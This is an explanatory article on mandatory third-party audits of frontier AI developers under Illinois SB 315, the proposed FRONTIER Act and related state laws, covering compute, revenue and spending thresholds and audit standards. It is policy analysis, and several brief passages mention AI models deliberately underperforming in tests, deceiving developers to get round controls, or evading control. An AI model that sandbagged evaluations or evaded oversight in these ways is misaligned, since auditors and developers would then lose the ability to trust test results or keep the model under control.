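# Mandatory audits of frontier AI developers and the laws they build on

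## What a frontier AI audit is and how it entered the law

A frontier AI audit is an outside examination of a company that builds the most capable ("frontier") artificial intelligence models. The auditor reviews the company's records, computer systems and internal decisions to find out whether it manages its models' dangers as it has promised or as the law requires. Illinois became the first American state to require such audits on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would require them nationwide. Both texts borrow heavily from California and New York laws that require developers to publish safety documents but not to hire anyone to check them.

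### Audits, tests and inspections

People in the AI industry use "audit", "evaluation" and "testing" loosely, but the differences matter once a statute requires one of them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing power behind a model. An audit can draw on both. They define it as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can trust what the organisation has stated or know that it meets a standard. For a frontier AI audit, they also require the auditor to come from outside the company and have deep access to non-public information.

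Suppose a developer has promised to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold until two senior officers approve its release. A model evaluation is the test itself, in which the tester gives the model several hundred virology questions and counts the right answers. In a red-team test, people act as attackers. They might spend a week trying to get past the model's safeguards, then report which methods worked. An auditor checks whether the developer kept its promise. This means finding out whether the test took place before the release, whether the score crossed the threshold, and, if it did, whether the files hold signatures from two people who had the power to refuse. A government inspector could check the same things, but an inspector is an official who enters on the state's authority, while under the Illinois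 law and the FRONTIER Act the developer hires the auditor.

These categories overlap in practice. An auditor may use evaluation results as evidence, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluate models before release, with the developers' cooperation.

Enacted laws also require narrower audits than the ones Brundage and colleagues want. Their auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security and social effects such as addiction to AI, and would compare a company's practice with the best in the industry as well as with its own policies and the law. An Illinois auditor does a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer has substantially done what the statute requires, including following its own safety plan. The FRONTIER Act would add an adequacy assessment for the very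 largest developers, in which a federally licensed body judges whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the company promised.

### Why publication is not enough

Laws that require developers to publish their safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments have some force even without an auditor. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own published plan. Journalists, academics and rival companies can also read the documents and compare them.

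But the attorney general has to learn of the breach first, and it may not be evident from the published text. Developers may lawfully black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify what they removed. Some of these omissions are plainly right. Companies already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon, because the details could help someone do it. Other gaps are harder to defend. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, and that a reader can seldom tell whether the result carries over to ordinary use or whether the company softened or left out bad news.

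So there is a limit to how much developers can be asked to publish. An outside auditor can instead read the whole file under a duty of confidence and publish a conclusion, much as financial auditors do. The Illinois auditor, for instance, receives unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes under the act. Brundage and colleagues expect the hidden part of the record to grow, because developers may keep some powerful systems for internal use only and more capable models may deliberately underperform in tests.

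Developers also grade their own models, a separate problem that fuller disclosure would not fix. The company that decides whether its model is safe enough to release loses money if it decides the model is not. Its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even without pressure, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. A columnist from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to tell it.

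In the findings attached to the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate similarly noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. New York's legislators responded differently, by mandating standardised disclosure without an audit. This addresses inconsistencies between developers' documents but does much less about false statements in them.

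It is harder to establish how well audits would work. The best evidence that Brundage and colleagues offer is pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is a good argument for letting outsiders in, but the testers were examining models, not whether a company followed its own written policies. Brundage's co-authors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which could get more work if audits became compulsory. The group acknowledges that an audit needs a meaningful standard to measure against, that it costs money, and that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

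A government agency with inspectors and full access would also solve the problem of developers grading themselves. But Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, partly because they do not want to depend entirely on governments having the expertise, staff and speed the job needs. American lawmakers have so far leaned toward private auditors too.

### The terms the laws share

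The state laws and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same definitions, and most of the later argument about audits turns on them.

A *foundation model* is an AI model that is trained on a broad set of data, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to many tasks. This includes the model behind a general chatbot but not a program that only analyzes chest X-rays. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The count includes any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model). A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The heavier duties apply to a *large frontier developer*, which the three states define as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million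 in revenue in the preceding year.

*Catastrophic risk* has a precise and rather narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
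- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The FRONTIER Act changed the first of these, adding cyber weapons and replacing "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available. All versions exclude information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Because the harm must come from a "single incident", a chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time over a year would probably fall outside the definition, however large the total, and so outside most of what a statutory auditor examines.

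A *frontier AI framework* is the document in which a large developer sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly lists ten topics for it to cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, and the protection of *model weights*, the learned numbers that determine what a model does and that a thief could copy. The developer must write the framework, publish it and comply with it, but it also chooses the thresholds. An auditor who checks compliance is therefore largely checking whether the company kept promises it wrote itself, so a cautious company can fail an audit that a company with vague promises would pass. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would limit developers' freedom by having a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks.

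A frontier developer publishes a *transparency report* whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Under the state laws, large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The industry already produces similar documents, called model cards or system cards.

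A *critical safety incident* is an event that the developer must report to the authorities. There are four kinds: unauthorised access to model weights, including theft or tampering; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model; and a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In Illinois and New York, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so stealing a frontier model would not by itself be a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition.

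### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

The first serious attempt to mandate audits was California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

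Wiener tried again with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Lawmakers dropped an audit clause from the bill before Newsom signed it in September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two states, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers.

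Summaries of two different versions of New York's law are in circulation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In addition to the compute test, the original version required a frontier model to have cost more than $100 million in computing, unless its developer had derived it from another frontier model by knowledge distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one). Its casualty threshold was 100 people. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives these outdated figures for New York. The text that the New York State Senate passed in 2026 has no cost test and sets the casualty threshold at "more than fifty people", as in California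 and Illinois.

The amendment also removed a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley reports that it deleted an annual independent audit requirement and a whistleblower section as well, though law firms' accounts differ on whether the December version still had the audit requirement. The current text has no audit requirement or whistleblower section and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

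Illinois then adopted the common template and restored the audit requirement. The bill passed the legislature at the end of May 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and Pritzker signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third law on the same model and the audit as its most notable addition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028, so no developer has yet undergone an audit under it.

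The FRONTIER Act followed within three weeks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it with four colleagues, and the House sent it to committee the same day. It grew out of a longer draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), whose table of contents listed a section on protection for AI whistleblowers. The introduced bill has no such section. A separate proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), covers that subject. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on the subjects it covers, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

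| Law or bill | Framework | Reports | Whistleblower protection | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes, as a "safety and security protocol" | Incidents within 72 hours; yearly compliance statement | Yes | Yearly, independent, from 2026 |
| California SB 53 (in effect since January 2026) | Yes | Transparency reports; incidents within 15 days | Yes | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (effective January 2027) | Yes | Transparency reports; incidents within 72 hours | None in the act | None |
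| Illinois SB 315 (effective January 2027) | Yes, from 2028 | Transparency reports; incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yearly compliance audit, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | Yes | Transparency reports; incidents within 72 hours | None in the bill | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; continuing adequacy assessment as well for very large ones |

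## The thresholds that decide who is audited

A developer has to hire an auditor only after it crosses numerical thresholds set by statute. In Illinois these are 10^26 operations of compute and $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act keeps the compute threshold, sets a much lower revenue threshold, and adds one for spending on AI development. The European Union does not require a yearly audit like the American ones, but it regulates many of the same companies. Its compute threshold is ten times lower, and its officials can add models based on their capabilities.

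These thresholds are proxies for how much harm a company's models could do, which nobody can measure directly. They determine whether a company falls under the law and which of its models the framework, the reports and the audit have to cover. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 suggest that a threshold of 10^26 operations works tolerably for selecting companies but badly for selecting models.

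The federal numbers below come from the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill and may still change. Trahan released an update in November. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), it adds a federal floor for AI legislation and a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

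### Computing power

Training compute measures the effort that went into one model. Its great advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run. Suppose a company uses 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that peak. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second. The total is about 8.6 × 10^25 operations after 100 days and passes 10^26 on day 116. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, favoured compute over other measures of the effort put into a model for this kind of rule, though preferably combined with another criterion.

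Later training also counts, including reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers). A model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model.

The definition is less clear when a company modifies somebody else's model. Suppose a bank with $2 billion in revenue downloads an openly released model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it on its own documents. The total computation used to train the resulting model exceeds 10^26 operations. But the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which suggests that the bank must have done that much computing itself. This is probably the better reading, since the alternative would require audits of banks, but the text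 is ambiguous. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are clearer. A company that modifies another's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

Other gaps are harder to close by interpretation. When a developer distils a large model into a small one, the American definitions do not mention the operations used to train the large one, and New York's amendment removed the state's special rule for such models. The EU's AI Act does count the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Neither approach counts improvements made after training, such as giving a model better tools or letting it work longer on each problem.

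The developer can check the figure against its own logs. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many its customer used and for how long, but not always for what. Everyone else has to estimate the figure from clues such as the model's price and speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers.

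### Revenue and spending

Legislators use revenue thresholds mainly to spare small firms. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it has little to do with danger. It is also easy to verify, because companies already keep revenue figures for tax authorities and lenders. Illinois counts revenue from all sources, including affiliates, so a laboratory inside a large retailer could not avoid the threshold by selling nothing itself.

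The affiliate rule in the federal bill is weaker as written. Taken literally, the July text covers only control through an intermediary, so a parent company that owned a laboratory directly would not count as an affiliate. This looks like a drafting error, but it would be a serious one if it stayed in the bill.

A revenue test works worst for young companies, which can raise billions of dollars from investors years before they have many customers. Low sales do not make their models safer. The Illinois test also takes effect late, since a company whose revenue first exceeds $500 million during 2029 does not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2030, and then has 90 days to retain an auditor. The $500 million figure did not come from an analysis of risk. In September 2025, a committee analysis for the California State Assembly listed a higher revenue threshold among the changes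 made to SB 53 to answer its opponents, along with the removal of independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

The FRONTIER Act deals with young companies by making spending the main test. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the Illinois figure. The top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. Developers repeat the calculation on the first day of every month.

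Spending is a better proxy for what a company is able to build, but it is harder to verify. The bill covers spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company accounts for it. Ordinary accounts have no line for this total. A developer that uses the same chips to train models and serve customers has to divide their cost between the two, and there is more than one defensible way to do so. The definition also covers all AI development, so a carmaker's spending on self-driving software would count if the carmaker also trained a frontier model.

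The bill also gives the regulator little information for checking whether a developer meets the thresholds. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, listing names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not compute, revenue or spending. A company that wrongly classified itself as below a threshold would not register at all.

Because the revenue and spending tests apply together, a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would fall in neither tier. Growth also makes the dollar thresholds become outdated quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that presumably paid for serving customers and would not count toward the spending test. Even so, a company whose spending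 quadruples every year goes from $1 billion a year to $10 billion in about 20 months.

### Capability

A capability test measures what a model can do, which is much closer to what legislators care about. The EU combines a capability test with a compute threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and reach. The Act presumes that a model has high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

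Designation can cover an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold. But a developer cannot know before training how officials will judge the model, and it may dispute their evidence for months while the model is in use.

The capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks determine when a developer must add safeguards, not whether the law covers it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers name dangerous abilities in advance and then test for them. In one kind of test, novices try to complete a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. Such a test gives much better evidence about danger than a count of training operations. But it is slow and expensive, and if the same thresholds decided who fell under the law, each company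 would be deciding whether it was exempt.

Brundage and colleagues avoid this by defining frontier AI, in an appendix to their audit proposal, as AI within a year of the state of the art. This definition keeps up with progress and does not exempt models because they were trained efficiently. But it requires an agreed way to rank models and someone who knows what the state of the art is, which can be hard when the best model is one that a company uses internally and has not announced. It also stops covering older models that are still dangerous. A model that could help to make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, but the definition no longer covers it if it is two years behind.

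Some drafters have combined several kinds of threshold. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists tests of valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, compute and number of staff, and adds a separate capability requirement. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the California legislature's fiscal adviser, described a proposal of this design in which a new state commission would define the capability threshold. Combining tests gives a company fewer ways to avoid an audit, but this design leaves the hardest part of the definition to the commission.

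### Three invented developers

The tests interact in ways that are easier to see with examples.

Alder had $8 billion in revenue last year, has spent $25 billion on AI development over 36 months, and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Birch is a young company whose only revenue so far is the $200 million it earned last year. It has spent $3 billion over 36 months and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Cedar is an established technology company with $20 billion in revenue, and its largest model was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations.

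| Developer | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU presumption of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Large frontier developer: audit | Very large: audit and adequacy assessment | Yes |
| Birch | Frontier developer only: no audit | Large: audit | Yes |
| Cedar | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |

Everyone had Alder in mind. The federal bill differs only in adding the adequacy assessment. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

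Birch trained its model with twice the threshold amount of compute, but Illinois requires it only to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't need a framework or an auditor. The federal bill's spending test is meant to cover developers like Birch, whose $3 billion in spending puts it in the audited group. The federal approach is better because having few customers doesn't limit what Birch's model can do.

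Neither American law covers Cedar, because the size tests apply only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold. But another 2.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on the same model would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26. Cedar would immediately become a large frontier developer under Illinois law, and from 2028 it would have 90 days to retain an auditor.

### When leading models fall below the line

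Cedar's case is plausible, even though one would expect a rich company's best model to be well over the line. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, so it is close to the count that the statutes use.

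Anthropic very probably remains covered. A company needs only one model above the line to count as a frontier developer, and Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves room for exceptions. In the same LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26. The federal bill also applies to any company that "has trained" a frontier model, so a developer would still be covered if it later trained only smaller ones. This is less clear under the Illinois definition, which uses the present tense ("trains, or initiates the training of").

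The effect on models is much larger. The mandatory framework, the transparency report and even the definition of catastrophic risk concern only frontier models. So if Kaplan's figures are typical of the industry, an auditor could examine a company thoroughly and find full compliance without having any statutory reason to look at most of the models the public uses. A developer may choose to apply its framework to all its models, and the Illinois act encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving smaller ones.

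The disclosure also suggests that training compute is hard to verify from outside. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Nesov had estimated that one generation took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. After reading the new figures, he halved his estimate of the hardware used, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold without anyone but the developer knowing.

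24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported in October that a bill Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would eventually cover much smaller companies. He argued that the proposed threshold was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That may be true of the very largest models, but for most of the Claude models released in 2026 the gap is less than tenfold.

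Sacks's worry about start-ups is fair if compute is the only test, but it is much weaker if the law also has a size test, because a company with little revenue or spending would not need an auditor. It would still have to publish transparency reports, which the American laws require of frontier developers of any size. California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, avoids even that problem by applying its main duties only to developers that meet both tests: more than $1 billion in frontier research spending over 12 months and at least one model above 10^25. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. The bill would limit how much computing large developers devote to AI research rather than require audits, but the same two tests would work for an audit law.

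### Two years of efficiency gains

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) placed models and benchmarks on a common scale and estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, performance that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The computation needed would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. A training run that costs $100 million now would cost less than $3 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

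By the same calculation, a model trained two years from now with just under 10^26 operations would be exempt but would perform like one trained today with 3.6 × 10^27.

The factor of 36 is best treated as a rough guide. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Gains measured on the largest models may therefore shrink when a developer tries to match today's performance on a small budget. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. If efficiency grew threefold a year, half the estimated rate, the computation needed after two years would still fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a ninth of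 the American threshold.

One alternative is to measure how well a model has learned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers pace themselves with limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss falls when a developer trains more efficiently as well as when it trains longer, so it would reflect gains that a count of operations misses. But as Kaplan points out, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. An outsider would also need access to the model to check its loss.

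### Who can move the thresholds

If a fixed threshold goes out of date this quickly, it matters who can change it. In Illinois only the legislature can, though from January 2029 the state's emergency management agency will publish a yearly report that may recommend changes to the act. In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

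California's earlier proposals gave officials a similar power, but its final law does not. *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An early version of *SB 53* let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. Under the final version, the Department of Technology can only advise. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider federal and international thresholds, whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

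Compute does well on all of these except the last. Kaplan's disclosure came less than a month before the first recommendations were due. The California Legislature had expected this kind of difficulty, and acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

In a separate review in November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, went further. It recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Taken literally, "all AI companies" would remove the size threshold for those standards. Legislators would then have to decide how much verification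 a ten-person start-up should pay for, a decision that thresholds are meant to avoid.

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

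There is a sensible case for this. A company planning a training run would know that no official could bring it under the act halfway through, and only Congress could impose the burden on a new group of businesses. Inflation and rising AI budgets also push more companies over the dollar thresholds each year, and cheaper chips push more over the compute threshold, so without increases the law could end up covering firms well behind the leaders. If officials could lower the thresholds, large developers might lobby for changes that burden their smaller rivals.

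The bill gives the official a goal that may require lowering the thresholds, which it forbids the official to do. The thresholds are supposed to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, and the official must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If the review found that models trained with 10^25 operations can now give serious help with a biological weapon, the official could publish that finding and decline to raise the compute threshold, but would have to wait for Congress to lower it. Under the July text, states could not fill the gap with their own audit laws.

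Where the thresholds should sit depends on the law's purpose. If audits are meant for whichever companies are furthest ahead, because they meet new dangers first, the threshold should rise with the industry, and a regulator mostly needs the power to raise it. If audits are meant for any model that can do a given amount of harm, the threshold has to fall as efficiency improves. The bill's criterion is catastrophic risk, which fits the second purpose. A raise-only rule therefore suits the revenue and spending tests far better than the compute threshold. Congress could let the official move the compute threshold both ways and keep the $1 billion spending test to protect small companies, at least from the audit. The 180-day delay would still give developers notice.

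## The annual compliance audit

The Illinois auditor's main task is to decide whether a developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act, which requires developers, among other things, to follow their own frontier AI frameworks. A company can pass without having safe models, and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit covers even less, though that bill would also set federal minimum requirements for frameworks.

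### From hiring to publication

The audit and framework duties both begin on 1 January 2028, though a company that qualifies later has 90 days to retain an auditor. An auditor who starts work in the first week will be checking promises that have been enforceable under Illinois law for only a few days. The rest of the act, including the requirements for transparency reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, takes effect a year earlier. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It also does not specify the period an audit must cover, so the first auditors and their clients will have to decide whether to look back at 2027.

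The developer chooses the auditor, who needs no licence. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The act also bars financial ties between the developer and the auditor, and any fee that depends on the audit's result.

The auditor can see all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work. If the public framework redacts the test score at which a model counts as dangerous, the auditor can read that score and compare it with the test results. "Materials" clearly includes documents and logs, but it is less clear whether it includes interviews with staff or direct use of the company's systems. An auditor who has to judge whether senior staff have real authority can hardly do so from an organisation chart, so a careful auditor would write interviews into the contract.

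In return, the developer may impose security rules, on much the same grounds that allow it to redact its publications. It can require the auditor to read files on its premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since nobody should leave the building with a description of how to defeat a model's biological safeguards on a laptop. But an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to defend a conclusion six months later. The legislature evidently expected auditors to keep some records, because it exempted any of their notes and work papers that reach state officials from public-records requests.

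The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts;
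- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the signature of the lead auditor, who certifies the results.

The auditor has the most room for judgement when assessing internal controls. Suppose a company tested every model on time, but only because one conscientious employee kept a list. The auditor can report full compliance and also warn that the system would fail if she left.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the unredacted version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

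The developer also decides what to redact, within the limits that apply to its other publications. It could properly redact the contents of a biological test, but not a finding that it released the model before the test was complete, unless one of the permitted grounds applied. Officials would find it hard to tell whether a redaction was proper, because they too get a redacted copy when they ask for the report. The act gives them no routine way to get an unredacted one. The legislature seems to have expected them to obtain one occasionally, perhaps in a lawsuit, because the public-records exemption mentions unredacted audit reports in officials' possession.

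### Substantial compliance and material deviations

The act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviations". Lawyers generally use "substantial compliance" to mean that someone met the essential requirements despite minor defects. In financial auditing, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. An AI auditor who used that test would give more weight to how important the breaches were than to how many there were.

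A developer might promise to test each of its models for biological-weapons capability, then release eight in a year. If it published all eight transparency reports a day late, it would break the law eight times, but few readers would change their view of its safety. Releasing its most capable model without the promised test would be only one violation, but plainly a material deviation, because the promise mattered most for that model.

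It is harder to say whether the company substantially complied overall, since it tested seven of eight models. The act treats the overall verdict and the list of deviations as separate items, and it does not rule out substantial compliance when there is a material deviation. One auditor could therefore report substantial compliance with a single material deviation, while another could report non-compliance on the same facts. Until auditors settle on a common practice, readers will learn more from the description of what went wrong than from the verdict. A bad verdict has no automatic consequence, though the attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that failed to follow its framework.

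### Auditing standards without an AI standard

An Illinois auditor must work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". To an American accountant, the first four words mean the rules that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and others wrote for audits of financial statements. Nobody can apply those rules literally to a test of whether a chatbot helps to make a weapon. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) criticizes the statute for describing a profession that does not exist.

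Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress had made much the same objection to the bill, calling an audit requirement premature when there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this argument weak, partly because the audits do not begin until 2028. The delay gives firms time to hire people and draft methods. But the act makes no agency responsible for writing audit standards, so the industry, the accountants or the auditors themselves will have to write them.

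The most workable reading is that auditors should borrow the standards accountants use for subjects other than financial statements. The AICPA has attestation standards, including one for checking compliance with laws and contracts, and the international equivalent is ISAE 3000. Both require auditors to plan the work, gather enough reliable evidence, keep records and explain the basis for their conclusion.

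To check a developer's promise to test every model before release, an auditor would first get a list of releases from the deployment logs, since the safety team's own list might omit a model the team overlooked. The auditor would then match each release to a dated test result and rescore a sample of the answers. Finally, the auditor would check that the people who approved each release saw its test result before signing off.

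These standards don't define what a good safety test is. Financial auditors have separate accounting standards that determine how a company should present its accounts. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, so auditors largely use the developer's own framework instead.

The attestation standards would still improve some frameworks, because they require suitable criteria, which must be measurable and objective enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions. "We will not release a model that scores above 60 per cent on this test" meets that requirement, but "We take appropriate steps to protect model weights" is too vague. An auditor who followed the standards would have to ask the developer for something more precise, or explain in the report why no conclusion was possible. That would discourage vague promises, but not precise ones that are far too weak.

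### What the Illinois audit leaves out

Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues describe an annual audit of developers' compliance, without limiting it to part of the act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the auditor as "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds closer to a judgement about safety. Akerman describes a check on whether developers follow their stated protocols.

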